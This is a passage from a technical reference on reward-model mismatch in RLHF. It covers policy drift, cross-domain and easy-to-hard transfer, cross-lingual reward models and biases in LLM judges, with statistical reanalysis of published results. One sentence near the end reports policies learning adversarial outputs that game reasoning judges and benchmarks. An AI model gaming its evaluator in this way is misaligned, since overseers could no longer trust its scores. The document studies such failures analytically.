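π is the probability of an output under the current policy, and π₁ is its probability under the SFT model. If the current policy is twice as likely as the SFT model to generate each of the two outputs, the pair gets a weight of 4, and if it is half as likely, the pair gets a weight of 1/4. The retrained reward model is then most accurate on the kind of text the current policy generates, and its errors shift to text the policy now rarely generates.

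The researchers tested this in a simulation where a strong reward model both labelled the training pairs and judged the final policies. The win rates below are against the reference answers in each dataset, not the SFT model's outputs.

| Task and policy | Ordinary PPO or GRPO | With corrected reward models |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.9 | 73.6 |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5 | 89.6 |
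| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 47.3 | 75.4 |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 64.9 | 79.8 |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 21.3 | 24.5 |
| Chat, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1 | 69.5 |

The first row is an average of three runs, and the others are single runs. The correction helped in every case, but much more for summaries than for chat. When the language model GPT-4.1 nano replaced the strong reward model as both labeller and judge, the win rate for summaries rose from 57.0% to 70.4%.

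However, the weighting may account for only a small part of the gain. Each time Ackermann and colleagues retrained the reward model, they also changed the KL penalty to measure distance from the latest policy instead of the SFT model. In a separate run with Pythia 1B, ordinary PPO reached 59.6%, PPO with only the penalty changed reached 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%. About two thirds of the gain therefore came without retraining the reward model.

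The weights were also nearly uniform. For long texts, the raw ratios become so extreme that a few pairs would dominate training, so the researchers raised each weight to the power of 0.001, which turns a weight of one million into 1.014. Their ablations do not include a reward model retrained with equal weights, which would show whether even the remaining four points came from matching the data to the policy. The theoretical case that drift makes a reward model less suitable is stronger than the evidence that this method fixes the problem.

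A more direct remedy is to label new outputs from the policy itself. In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model for image captions, built as a small scoring layer on top of a frozen vision-language model. The layer first learned to score captions from the web above copies in which a program had changed a detail, such as the colour of a fence. The researchers then had the policy write 16 candidate captions per image, labelled them with inexpensive automatic checks, and retrained the layer on these labels.

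Selecting captions with the retrained layer reduced a standard measure of hallucinated objects by 5.1 points compared with the policy's ordinary captions, but the layer's accuracy fell on every reward-model benchmark. Better matching therefore made the reward model more useful but less accurate on general tests, whereas the mismatch in RewardBench 2 had the opposite effect in PPO. The new labels also came from a different source than the old ones, so the match with the policy's outputs was not the only change.

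### From mathematics to other subjects

Most research on domain transfer concerns process reward models, which score each step of a worked solution instead of only the whole answer. Most of these models are trained on mathematics. *VersaPRM* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested several mathematics-trained models on 14 subjects, with about 150 multiple-choice questions in each.

The policy, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, wrote 16 solutions per question. The researchers compared an ordinary majority vote, which picks the most frequent final answer, with a weighted vote, in which each solution counted in proportion to the lowest score the reward model gave any of its steps. The table gives the accuracy of the majority vote in per cent and the change in percentage points when each of two mathematical reward models was used to weight the vote.

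| Subject | Majority vote | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | Math-Shepherd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 62.40 | +4.80 | +1.73 |
| Physics | 58.53 | +2.94 | +3.34 |
| Chemistry | 58.67 | +2.00 | +1.46 |
| Law | 35.93 | +0.35 | +1.31 |
| History | 49.20 | +0.20 | +0.67 |
| Philosophy | 44.83 | +0.34 | −0.13 |
| All except mathematics | 56.61 | +0.71 | +0.40 |

The benefit carried over to physics and chemistry, where many questions involve calculation, but almost disappeared elsewhere. Math-Shepherd helped more in physics than in mathematics, but Zeng and colleagues did not train a physics reward model, so it is unclear whether one would have helped more. With best-of-n instead of a weighted vote, the mathematical reward models did not beat the majority vote in any group of subjects outside mathematics.

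Zeng and colleagues then trained a mathematical reward model further on about 84,000 solutions from all 14 subjects. In law, this model improved on the majority vote by 7.9 points, compared with 1.3 for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM. The training solutions came from the same policy and the same collection of questions as the test, so the model may have benefited from a familiar format as well as the wider range of subjects.

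To separate these effects, the researchers made two smaller training sets of equal size from the same material. One contained only mathematics and the other a random mixture of subjects. As expected, the mixture gave better results outside mathematics. It also gave slightly better results in mathematics, although at most about a tenth of the mixture was mathematical.

This experiment is the closest parallel to the language results, since replacing most of the matching data with data from other subjects did not make the reward model worse. But both versions started from a reward model already trained on a large mathematical dataset. The experiment therefore suggests that variety is more useful than more data on the same subject, but not that a reward model could do without mathematics altogether.

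Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, compared general reward models with specialists. For each of the same 14 subjects, they trained one reward model on that subject alone and tested it in best-of-16 against a reward model trained on all of them. The result depended on the type of reward model:

- Classifiers, which output a score directly, did much worse as specialists.
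- Generative reward models, which write out a check of the solution before giving a verdict, did only slightly worse as specialists and in some subjects did better.

The general reward models were trained on the specialist's data plus much more from other subjects. Lee and colleagues' comparison therefore tests the value of that additional data. They conclude that classifiers need more training data than one subject provides, so the specialists may have lost simply because they had seen too few examples. A fairer test of mismatch would use a reward model trained only on the other 13 subjects, but neither study includes one.

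### From easy problems to hard ones

A reward model may also be trained on the right subject but at the wrong level of difficulty. This matters in practice because people can label easy problems more reliably than hard ones. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024), language models trained on easy questions often did about as well on hard questions as models trained on hard ones. That work was not about reward models in particular.

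Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, applied the idea to reward models and reinforcement learning. They used MATH, a set of competition problems with five levels of difficulty, and treated levels 1 to 3 as easy. The SFT model and the process reward model both learned only from easy problems. The policy, based on the 7-billion-parameter model Llemma, then practised with PPO under three kinds of reward:

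1. A program checked the final answers to easy problems.
2. A program checked the final answers to all problems.
3. The policy practised on all problems. The process reward model scored the solutions, and the program checked final answers only for the easy problems.

The researchers ran the experiment with two datasets for the SFT model and the reward model. People labelled the solution steps in PRM800K, and an automatic method labelled those in MetaMath with Math-Shepherd. The table gives the percentage of 500 test problems that each policy solved.

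| Training | PRM800K, all levels | PRM800K, hard only | MetaMath, all levels | MetaMath, hard only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model, no PPO | 19.8 | 12.2 | 28.8 | 14.9 |
| Answers checked, easy problems | 27.4 | 14.1 | 32.2 | 15.3 |
| Answers checked, all problems | 25.6 | 10.7 | 31.2 | 13.4 |
| Reward model from easy problems | 29.4 | 14.9 | 34.0 | 16.0 |

With both datasets, training with the reward model that had never seen a labelled hard problem produced a better policy than training with the correct answers to all the problems. On the hard problems, the advantage was 4.2 points with PRM800K and 2.6 with MetaMath. These differences are only 11 and 7 problems out of about 260, so they could be due to chance.

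The comparison also changes the type of feedback. A process reward model rewards correct steps, while the program only checks whether the final answer is right. A weak policy seldom solves hard problems, so the program rarely gives it a reward. Sun and colleagues did not run PPO with a process reward model trained on hard problems, the control that would show whether easy training data was an advantage or just good enough. The closest figure they give is 33.0% for an earlier system trained on all levels, but other researchers built that system and the comparison was not controlled.

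The benefit also depended on the training algorithm. When the researchers used repeated rounds of DPO with the MetaMath data, practising on easy problems gave 34.0%. Adding hard problems scored by the same reward model reduced this to 29.2%.

Sun and colleagues found a similar transfer in programming. They trained a reward model on introductory problems and used it to choose among 16 programs written by a 34-billion-parameter policy. The share of problems solved rose from 6.2% with a single sample to 13.0%, and from 3.3% to 10.7% on interview-level problems. Here too, there was no reward model trained on the harder problems, so the result shows that a mismatched reward model can be useful, but not whether it is better than a matched one.

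### Results by type of mismatch

The table compares each mismatched reward model with the closest alternative that the researchers tested.

| Kind of mismatch | Study | Effect of the mismatch | Optimization method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model (Llama Instruct for a Tulu policy) | Malik and colleagues | Better by 1 to 3 points | Best-of-16 |
| Starting model (Llama Instruct for a Tulu policy) | Malik and colleagues | Worse by 3 to 6 points | PPO |
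| Prompts, along with the amount and origin of the data | Malik and colleagues | Worse by about 4 points | Best-of-16 |
| Prompts, along with the amount and origin of the data | Malik and colleagues | Worse by 1 to 3 points | PPO |
| Outputs (policy drift) | Ackermann and colleagues | Worse, though most of the measured gain from correcting it came from a change to the KL penalty | PPO and GRPO |
| Outputs (altered web captions) | Li and colleagues | Probably worse; retraining on the policy's own captions reduced hallucination, but the source of the labels changed too | Best-of-16 |
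| Subject (mathematics to other subjects) | Zeng and colleagues | Worse than a reward model trained on all subjects | Weighted vote and best-of-n |
| Subject (mostly other subjects, tested on mathematics) | Zeng and colleagues | Slightly better at equal size, after earlier training on mathematics | Weighted vote |
| Subject (all subjects instead of one) | Lee and colleagues | Much better for classifiers and mixed for generative reward models, but with far more data | Best-of-16 |
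| Difficulty (easy to hard mathematics) | Sun and colleagues | Better than checking all final answers by 3 to 4 points; no matched reward model | PPO |
| Difficulty (easy to hard programming) | Sun and colleagues | Better than no selection; no matched reward model | Best-of-16 |

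## Whether the other-language reward model is simply a better one

When PaLM-2-L judged the best-of-64 summaries, the English reward model gave the best results in all six languages. It was mismatched in five of them, but the mismatch may have nothing to do with its success. If the English reward model is better than the others at judging summaries in any language, it will give the best results whatever the policy's language. The results should then depend on the reward model's source language, and hardly at all on whether that language matches the policy's.

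### Splitting the win rates

The published win rates are enough to check this. Wu and colleagues did not split them in the following way; the calculation is this reference's own. Treat each of the 36 win rates as a sum of four parts:

win rate = overall average + source effect + target effect + remainder

A reward model's source effect is its average over all six policies minus the overall average of 58.8%. A policy's target effect is its average over all six reward models minus the same overall average. The target effect covers everything that makes one policy easier to improve than another, such as a weak SFT model. The matched combinations should have positive remainders if a match in language helps, and negative ones if a mismatch helps.

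For example, the German reward model averages 59.4%, which is 0.6 points above the overall average, and the German policies average 51.4%, which is 7.4 points below it. Adding both differences to the overall average gives a prediction of 52.0% for the German reward model with the German policy. The actual figure is 52.3%, so the remainder is +0.3 points.

| Language | Average as source | Average as target | Predicted when matched | Actual when matched | Remainder |
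|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 59.4 | 51.4 | 52.0 | 52.3 | +0.3 |
| English | 63.2 | 50.9 | 55.2 | 55.5 | +0.3 |
| Spanish | 58.9 | 62.2 | 62.3 | 62.4 | +0.1 |
| Russian | 55.5 | 66.5 | 63.2 | 63.6 | +0.4 |
| Turkish | 59.1 | 62.7 | 63.0 | 60.4 | −2.6 |
| Vietnamese | 56.7 | 59.1 | 57.0 | 58.0 | +1.0 |

The six remainders average −0.1, so matching the language made almost no difference on average. The choice of reward model mattered much more, as the English and Russian ones differ by nearly eight points. Only the Turkish remainder is large, and it is probably noise, because it is +0.2 when GPT-4 is the judge.

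Shuffling the combinations shows how large an effect this method could miss. There are 720 ways to pair the six policies one-to-one with the six reward models. Across all of these pairings, the average win rate has a mean of 58.8% and a standard deviation of 0.4 points. The matched pairing averages 58.7%, which is typical of a random pairing. A benefit or harm of two points from matching would have been detectable, but one of half a point would not.

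Similar calculations do show an effect of matching in other settings. In *Donors and Recipients*, Dymkiewicz, Vulić and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned nine models on tasks in one of eleven languages at a time and tested them in all eleven. As with the win rates above, the target language accounted for most of the variation, but training in another language gave only about 62% of the gain from training in the test language. Dobler and colleagues likewise found that policies learned most from questions in the test language. In both studies the policy itself was trained on text in the source language, whereas a reward model affects the policy only through its scores.

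### How often a matched reward model should lose

Mismatched reward models look more successful by number of wins than by average. In five of the six languages, at least one mismatched reward model beat the matched one, and 17 of the 30 mismatched combinations beat the matched combination for the same policy.

Suppose that the match is irrelevant and that the six reward models have a fixed order of quality, the same for every policy. The best one then wins everywhere. It is matched for one language and mismatched for the other five, so the matched reward model must lose in exactly five languages out of six. The number of mismatched combinations that win is also fixed. No rival beats the best reward model in its own language, one rival beats the second best in its own language, and so on up to five for the worst:

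0 + 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15 out of 30

The observed counts, five and 17, are therefore almost exactly what we would expect if matching the languages made no difference. Six equally good reward models would give the same expected counts, but the probability that the same one would come first in all six languages is 1 in 7,776. The English reward model's lead with this judge is thus unlikely to be luck.

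The same arithmetic helps interpret other surprising results about language transfer. Philippy, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When English Isn't the Best Teacher*, gave language models four worked examples in the prompt and varied the language of the examples. Examples in the test language worked best in only about 24% of cases. But each task had between 7 and 18 languages to choose from, so the test language would have come first in only about 9% of cases if matching made no difference. This is evidence that matching helps with examples in a prompt, even though some other language usually helps more. In the summarization experiment, the matched reward model came first in one language out of six, which is exactly the chance rate.

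### Other judges and dialogue

The table repeats the averages for the other experiments with LM judges. All figures are win rates in per cent.

| Experiment | Judge | Matched | Mismatched | Best source | Worst source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, best-of-64 | PaLM-2-L | 58.7 | 58.8 | English, 63.2 | Russian, 55.5 |
| Summaries, best-of-64 | GPT-4 | 58.6 | 58.4 | Turkish, 62.4 | Vietnamese, 55.6 |
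| Summaries, PPO | GPT-4 | 59.0 | 58.4 | Vietnamese, 61.0 | Russian, 56.2 |
| Dialogue, best-of-64 | PaLM-2-L | 59.3 | 58.2 | English, 62.5 | Russian, 53.4 |
| Dialogue, best-of-64 | GPT-4 | 52.9 | 54.2 | English, 57.4 | Russian, 49.2 |

The matched and mismatched averages never differ by more than 1.3 points, and neither is consistently higher. The best and worst reward models differ by five to nine points in every row.

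The large reversal in Russian dialogue also involved a reward model that was weak for every policy, including the one it matched. According to PaLM-2-L, the Russian reward model trailed the English one by 7.1 points on Russian, 9.5 on English and 10.7 on Spanish.

In the reversal at the start of this reference, which came from human judgments, the Spanish reward model beat the English one for an English policy by 3.8 points. It also won for the Spanish policy, by 4.4 points. In two other experiments with human judges, the Spanish reward model won for both policies on best-of-64 summaries, and the English one won for both on PPO summaries. For these two languages, the matched and mismatched averages are 62.0% and 61.7% for dialogue, 65.0% and 65.0% for best-of-64 summaries, and 62.1% and 62.3% for PPO summaries. With so few comparisons, such close agreement is partly luck, but nothing in the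 human results needs an explanation based on the mismatch.

### Why the English reward model might be better

The English reward models had the most ratings to learn from in both tasks. For summaries, they had about 14,000, compared with about 8,000 for each other language. For dialogue, both LM judges ranked the three reward models in order of how many rated pairs they had. Russian had the fewest ratings in both tasks and was the worst source in four of the five rows above.

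The amount of data cannot be the whole explanation. GPT-4 ranked the Turkish reward model slightly above the English one for best-of-64 summaries, although it had learned from only 7,855 ratings. The datasets also differ in other ways:

- **Variety.** Clark, Rijhwani and colleagues (2023), in *SEAHORSE*, the source of the summary ratings, collected English summaries from nine sources, eight models and the human authors. The other languages had six, because three of the models could write only English. The English reward model therefore saw a wider range of good and bad summaries.
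- **Agreement between raters.** This does not explain the ranking. On the question that Wu and colleagues used, two raters gave the same answer 76% of the time for Russian, 69% for English and 66% for German. The Russian ratings were the most consistent but produced one of the weakest reward models.
- **Who gave the ratings.** Volunteers wrote and ranked the dialogue data. According to Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues (2023), in *OpenAssistant Conversations*, a few very active users contributed a large share. The reward model for a language may partly reflect the taste of a few people, particularly for Russian, which has only 2,627 pairs.

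Machine-translating the ratings into the policy's language is a partial test of whether the English ratings' only advantage is their number. If it were, they should keep their lead after translation, but they mostly lost it. For the five non-English policies, the average win rate was 64.7% with the original English ratings and 58.7% with the translated ones, while the average for the other source languages fell by only about 0.4 points. English alone thus accounts for roughly three quarters of the shortfall that Wu and colleagues found when they compared translated with original ratings.

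Poor translations may be responsible, because the Vietnamese policy lost ten points while the Spanish and Turkish ones lost less than three. Another possibility is that ratings of English text are especially useful because the base model was pretrained on more English than any other language. *A Balanced Data Approach for Evaluating Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2022) used the same amount of pretraining text for each language and found that English was a relatively poor source for transfer to other languages. This suggests that English's usual strength comes from the quantity of text rather than the language itself.

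An English reward model trained on only 8,000 ratings would show how much the extra ratings matter. Wu and colleagues did not report one.

### Better policies without better accuracy

Matched reward models judged rated summaries more accurately than mismatched ones, averaging 70.2% against 66.7%. The matched reward model was the most accurate in five of the six languages but produced the best policy in only one. The English reward model ranked fifth of the six in average accuracy, at 66.9%. It was the least accurate of all on German summaries, at 62.2%, yet PaLM-2-L preferred the German policy trained with it.

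Part of the difference may come from how the researchers measured accuracy. These reward models predict a yes-or-no rating, so their accuracy depends on the cut-off between yes and no. The share of summaries with the more common rating ranges from 52.9% in German to 67.9% in Vietnamese. A reward model trained on English ratings might score nearly all German summaries too high or too low, which would make many of its yes-or-no predictions wrong. If every score were off by the same amount, best-of-64 would still select the same summary, because the order of the scores would not change. The English reward model may therefore be better at ranking summaries of the same article, which accuracy does not directly measure.

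### Translated preferences and the English advantage

Hong and colleagues' English reward model was more accurate than the matched ones but had no more training data, because all of them learned from versions of the same preference pairs. The matched ones, however, learned from machine translations. For more than half of the initial pool of pairs, language models wrote the answers and ArmoRM, another reward model, labelled the English versions. Translation can blur the difference between two answers or introduce a mistake into the better one, while the label stays the same. *M-RewardBench* (2024), a benchmark covering 23 languages, found that reward models perform better when the translations are better.

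A fairer comparison leaves out the English reward model and uses only the four trained on translations. The table gives averages over the Spanish, Italian, Korean and Chinese benchmarks, calculated from Hong and colleagues' published accuracies. The last column covers reward models trained on a translation into one of the other three languages.

| Base model | English reward model | Matched, translated | Mismatched, translated |
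|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 75.0 | 70.2 | 70.5 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion parameters | 75.5 | 72.3 | 72.9 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion parameters | 76.0 | 75.6 | 75.2 |

Among the reward models trained on translations, matching the language changed average accuracy by at most 0.6 points in either direction. The English reward model beat the matched ones by nearly five points with the Llama model, but by less than half a point with the largest model. With the largest model, the reward model trained on Spanish translations had the highest average accuracy, 77.0%.

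These averages hide large differences between types of question. On the Chinese benchmark, the English reward model based on Llama was 26.7 points ahead of the matched one on reasoning but 14.0 points behind on ordinary chat, where its accuracy of 54.7% was barely above guessing. The English reward model based on the larger Qwen model was still weak on chat, with an accuracy of 55.0% compared with 67.9% for the Chinese one. A developer of a Chinese chat assistant would have good reason to prefer the matched reward model.

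The failure on reasoning is also strange. The Chinese reward model based on Llama ranked 86.6% of the original English reasoning pairs correctly, but only 52.6% of their Chinese translations. The English reward model's accuracy fell less, from 95.5% to 79.3%. The Chinese reward model had evidently learned something useful about reasoning but could not apply it to Chinese text. It may have learned to reward some feature of machine-translated Chinese that was more common in the better answers in its training data. Hong and colleagues did not test for this.

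### Do other languages damage the base model?

Hong and colleagues propose a different reason for the English reward model's success: training on English changes the base model's internal representations least. To measure this, they gave each reward model the same passage in five languages and recorded the vector that its last layer produced for each version. They combined the five vectors into a matrix and calculated

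f = σ₁ / (σ₁ + σ₂ + σ₃ + σ₄ + σ₅)

where the σ are the matrix's singular values, which measure how far the vectors extend in each of five independent directions, with σ₁ the largest. If all five vectors point the same way, f is 1. If they have equal lengths and are all at right angles to each other, f is 1/5. A rise in f means that the representations of the five versions have become more alike, which Hong and colleagues call representation collapse.

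The English reward models stayed closest to their base models on this measure, and the Korean ones moved furthest towards collapse. The changes were greater in Llama than in Qwen, and using a matched reward model also reduced accuracy more in Llama.

This agreement is suggestive, but there were only five reward models for each base model, and poor translations could have caused both the collapse and the lower accuracy. A high f also may not be harmful, since a reward model that represented every translation of a passage identically would have an f of 1 and would judge all five languages by the same standard.

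### How much the policies gained

Hong and colleagues' headline result for policies is an average 9.5% increase in win rate across the four languages, measured against the original Qwen model before DPO rather than a policy trained with a matched reward model. In the detailed results, averaged over five runs, the largest gain is 9.3 percentage points, in Spanish. An average cannot exceed the largest gain, so either the 9.5% is a relative increase or one of the figures is wrong.

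The English reward model only tied with the matched ones in Chinese. This fits its mixed accuracy results, which were much better than theirs on Chinese reasoning and much worse on Chinese chat.

### The Vietnamese reward model

Ranking the reward models in a fixed order of quality cannot explain the Vietnamese model's results in Wu and colleagues' experiments. GPT-4 ranked it last of the six under best-of-64, but first under PPO for every policy except the Vietnamese one.

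With PaLM-2-L instead of GPT-4 as the judge, the Vietnamese reward model's PPO policies still had a higher average win rate (59.0%) than those of the Spanish (53.8%) and Russian (54.0%) reward models. Human judges also preferred the English summaries from the Vietnamese reward model's PPO policy to those from any other reward model's.

This success is not evident from the Vietnamese reward model's accuracy, which even on Vietnamese summaries was little better than that of always predicting the more common rating. A badly placed cut-off can lower accuracy without affecting how well a model ranks summaries, but this model also did poorly in best-of-64, which depends only on ranking.

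How far PPO moved the policies is a clue. The table gives each reward model's average over the six policies, with GPT-4's win rates in per cent.

| Source language | KL divergence under PPO, in nats | Win rate, PPO | Win rate, best-of-64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnamese | 1.98 | 61.0 | 55.6 |
| Turkish | 1.95 | 59.1 | 62.4 |
| Spanish | 1.72 | 58.1 | 59.1 |
| English | 1.33 | 59.0 | 61.9 |
| German | 0.81 | 57.7 | 55.9 |
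| Russian | 0.56 | 56.2 | 55.8 |

Under PPO, the reward models that moved the policies further in KL divergence generally produced higher win rates, with only English and Spanish out of order. But Wu and colleagues found no clear relation between KL divergence and win rate across individual combinations, and six reward-model averages are too few to establish one. The Turkish reward model also moved the policies about as far as the Vietnamese one but improved them less.

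Still, the pattern would explain why the Vietnamese reward model did well with PPO but not with best-of-64. The size of the differences between scores affects only PPO, so high reward variance on the policies' outputs could have compensated for mediocre ranking there. Wu and colleagues used the same KL coefficient for all the reward models and did not tune the settings for each combination. Some other reward models, such as the Russian one, may have done worse under PPO partly because their scores had too little influence on the policy.

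## How the way of measuring can produce the result

Every comparison so far depends on the choice of judge, prompt sample, opponent and stopping point for training. Any of these choices can make one reward model appear better than another, or hide a real difference.

### The matched reward model as judge

The cheapest judge is a reward model that the researchers have already trained. Wu and colleagues used the target-language reward model as a judge, and policies trained with mismatched reward models won far less often than they did with LM judges.

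When the matched reward model is also the judge, it cannot lose under best-of-64, because it is scoring its own selections. Under PPO a mismatched reward model can win, but the policy it is compared against was trained to raise the same score the test uses. A win for the mismatched model would therefore be unusually strong evidence in its favor, while a loss would tell us little.

The remedy is to use judges that played no part in training, so Wu and colleagues relied mainly on GPT-4, PaLM-2-L and people. These judges make mistakes too, and the effect of those mistakes depends on whether they are random.

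### How often the judges agree

The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which two judges preferred the same output. The figures for pairs of humans come from other data (the Seahorse ratings for summaries and two earlier studies for dialogue). The last column was calculated for this reference.

| Task | PaLM-2-L and humans | GPT-4 and humans | Two humans | PaLM-2-L and GPT-4 | PaLM-2-L and GPT-4, if errors were independent |
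|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English summaries | 65 | 69 | 63 | 72 | 72 |
| Spanish summaries | 66 | 62 | 67 | 71 | 61 |
| English dialogue | 69 | 59 | 63–66 | 75 | 61–63 |
| Spanish dialogue | 62 | 60 | 63–66 | 73 | 58–59 |

The LM judges agree with people about as often as people agree with each other, which Wu and colleagues take as support for using LM judges. They also tested PaLM-2-L on pairs that people had already rated, and it chose the higher-rated output 71% to 78% of the time, with little variation between languages.

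The last two columns are less reassuring. Suppose that each judge, human or model, recognizes the better output at a fixed rate and that their errors are independent. The agreement between the two LM judges then follows from the other three figures:

2 × agreement − 1 = (2 × 0.65 − 1) × (2 × 0.69 − 1) / (2 × 0.63 − 1) = 0.44

For English summaries, this calculation gives an agreement of 72%, exactly as observed. In the other three rows, the LM judges agree at least ten percentage points more often than they would if their errors were independent. These estimates are rough because the human samples are small, but they suggest that GPT-4 and PaLM-2-L share some preferences that people don't. So when both LM judges favour the same reward model, the second verdict adds less evidence than it seems to.

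### Random errors shrink a gap and bias can reverse it

Let w be the share of comparisons in which people prefer the optimized policy's output, and a the rate at which an LM judge agrees with people. If the judge is equally likely to err in either direction, its win rate will be

observed = a × w + (1 − a) × (1 − w)

With w = 0.70 and a = 0.69, the observed win rate is only 0.58. The judge's random errors multiply any gap between two policies by 2a − 1, here 0.38, so a ten-point lead appears as about four points. This factor is positive for any judge that does better than chance, so random errors can hide a difference but cannot, on average, put the worse policy ahead.

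In the opening example, people gave the English and Spanish reward models win rates of 67.6% and 71.4%, while GPT-4 gave them 53.7% and 50.7%. GPT-4 agreed with people only 59% of the time on this task, so the formula predicts GPT-4 win rates of 53.2% and 53.9%. Most of the apparent disagreement about how much optimization helped is therefore noise in GPT-4's judgments. GPT-4 still ranks the two models in the opposite order from people, but with only 472 prompts, each of its win rates could be off by four or five points.

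Shrinkage also affects the close averages in the previous section. For best-of-64 summaries, the matched and mismatched averages differed by 0.1 or 0.2 points, which would correspond to less than one point in human preferences. For dialogue, the 1.2-point advantage GPT-4 gave mismatched reward models could correspond to six or seven points in human preferences, but PaLM-2-L favoured the matched ones on the same task.

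Judges may also err more in one direction than the other. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the general formula:

observed = q₁ × w + (1 − q₀) × (1 − w)

If the judge recognizes a real win with probability q₁ = 0.9 and a real loss with probability q₀ = 0.7, a policy that has not improved (true win rate w = 0.5) appears to win 60% of the time. These errors inflate every win rate near 50%, but they don't change the order of the policies if q₁ and q₀ are the same for all of them.

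A reversal requires a judge whose error rates differ between the policies. Suppose people prefer a matched policy's outputs 65% of the time, and the judge correctly labels 70% of its wins and 70% of its losses. The policy's measured win rate is then 56%. A mismatched policy has a true win rate of only 60%, but the judge favors its style, correctly labeling 80% of its wins and only 60% of its losses. Its measured win rate is 64%, eight points higher than the better policy's.

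*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports such a reversal in real data. The language model Mistral Large marked the answers that two other models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, gave to exam questions with known solutions. In mathematics, the two models' true accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points, but the judge's marks put the less accurate one ahead by 4.6 points. In biology, q₁ + q₀ − 1, which is zero for a judge that guesses, was 0.38 for Qwen's answers and 0.09 for Gemma's.

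Researchers can correct for such errors by having people label some of the same outputs, estimating q₁ and q₀, and solving the formula for w. In one example by Lee, Zeng and colleagues, about 200 labels narrow the uncertainty to a range of ten points. Fiedler shows that each policy needs its own labels. Applying one policy's error rates to another can give a confident answer in the wrong direction, and in some simulations it was worse than no correction.

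### Biases that could favour a mismatched reward model

If a mismatched reward model favours long answers more strongly than the matched one does, an LM judge may rate its policy's answers higher just because they are longer. In the AlpacaEval benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo compares models' answers with those of a fixed opponent. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) reports a correlation of 81.4% between the benchmark's ranking of 20 models and a ranking based on human votes. A statistical correction for answer length raised the correlation to 95.0%.

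The dialogue reward models of Wu and colleagues depended partly on length. They agreed with a rule based only on length on 72.6% of rated pairs, compared with the 56.6% expected by chance given their accuracies. On Russian pairs, the rule was right 71.1% of the time and the Russian reward model 64.4%. Wu and colleagues did not publish length-corrected win rates, so length may have contributed to the English reward model's large lead in Russian dialogue. In the experiments of Yang and colleagues, the length correction was large.

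Judges may also prefer text that resembles the output of a related model. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned copies of a small model on answers by GPT-4o or by Gemini 1.5, then had both larger models judge the copies. Their leakage score compares a judge's win rate for its own "student", the copy trained on its answers, with the average of the two judges' win rates for that student. If one judge gives its student 60% and the other gives the same student 40%, the first judge's rate is 20% above the average of 50%. The score is the mean of this excess for the two students.

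| Relation between the judge and the model that supplied the training data | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model, which wrote the answers | 23.6% |
| Same series (for example, GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo) | 8.9% |
| Same family but another series (GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo) | 2.8% |
| Same model, which only chose between pairs of answers for DPO | 5.2% |

The last row is closest to the case of a reward model, which affects the policy only through its preferences. The effect there is fairly small. It also varied with the judges, and was close to zero between GPT-4o and Llama 3.3. Much of the bias came from superficial features. In a later version of the test, having another model rewrite the answers to remove their characteristic style reduced the score from 17.5% to 9.0%.

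This bias could make a reward model from the judge's family look better than one from the policy's family. It cannot easily explain the language results, because people supplied the ratings in Wu and colleagues' study and all the reward models for a given task came from the same base model.

Third, a judge may apply different standards in different languages. *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) measured how well models' verdicts in English matched their verdicts in other languages, using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. On mathematics problems, Llama 3.3 70B's kappa between Telugu and English was 0.002. Agreement was generally higher for European languages.

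A judge that is weak in the target language may rely on layout or length, and so favour any reward model that rewards the same features. The steady accuracy of PaLM-2-L makes this less worrying for the languages that Wu and colleagues tested, but experiments in languages with less training text would need a separate check of the judge's accuracy. Averaging verdicts across languages is not a dependable solution. In *When Languages Disagree* (2026), a simple vote across languages was unstable, and on two of the test sets it did substantially worse than a single judge.

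The usual defence against all these biases is to repeat the evaluation with another judge. *LLM-as-a-Tutor* (2026) replaced GPT-5-mini with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and the same training method still had the highest average. *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) replaced DeepSeek-V4-Flash with GPT-4.1, and the best method remained the best on all four benchmarks.

Such a check catches one judge's peculiarities but misses weaknesses that several judges share. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), policies trained with reasoning judges learned to write adversarial outputs, which earn high scores through tricks rather than quality. The tricks also worked on a widely used benchmark and on judges as strong as GPT-4.1.

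### Too few human comparisons

Human judges avoid most of these problems, but Wu and colleagues had only 250 human comparisons for each PPO policy and 100 for each best-of-64 policy. With so few comparisons, the sampling error of a single win rate is large, and the error of the gap between two policies is larger. If the two samples are independent, the error of the gap is roughly eight percentage points either way for PPO and thirteen for best-of-64.

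The two most striking human evaluation results are well within these margins. In English dialogue, the Spanish reward model led the English one by 3.8 points. Two equally good reward models would differ by at least 3.8 points more than half the time. In English summaries with PPO, the Vietnamese reward model led the English one by 4.8 points, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in four. The Vietnamese model was also the best of the English model's five rivals, which makes a chance lead even more likely.

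Sampling error is as likely to favour the policy trained with the matched reward model as the one trained with the mismatched model. It still makes surprising claims more prominent, because readers remember the reversals and not the many comparisons that came out as expected. An 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 3.8 points would have required about 2,300 comparisons for each policy.

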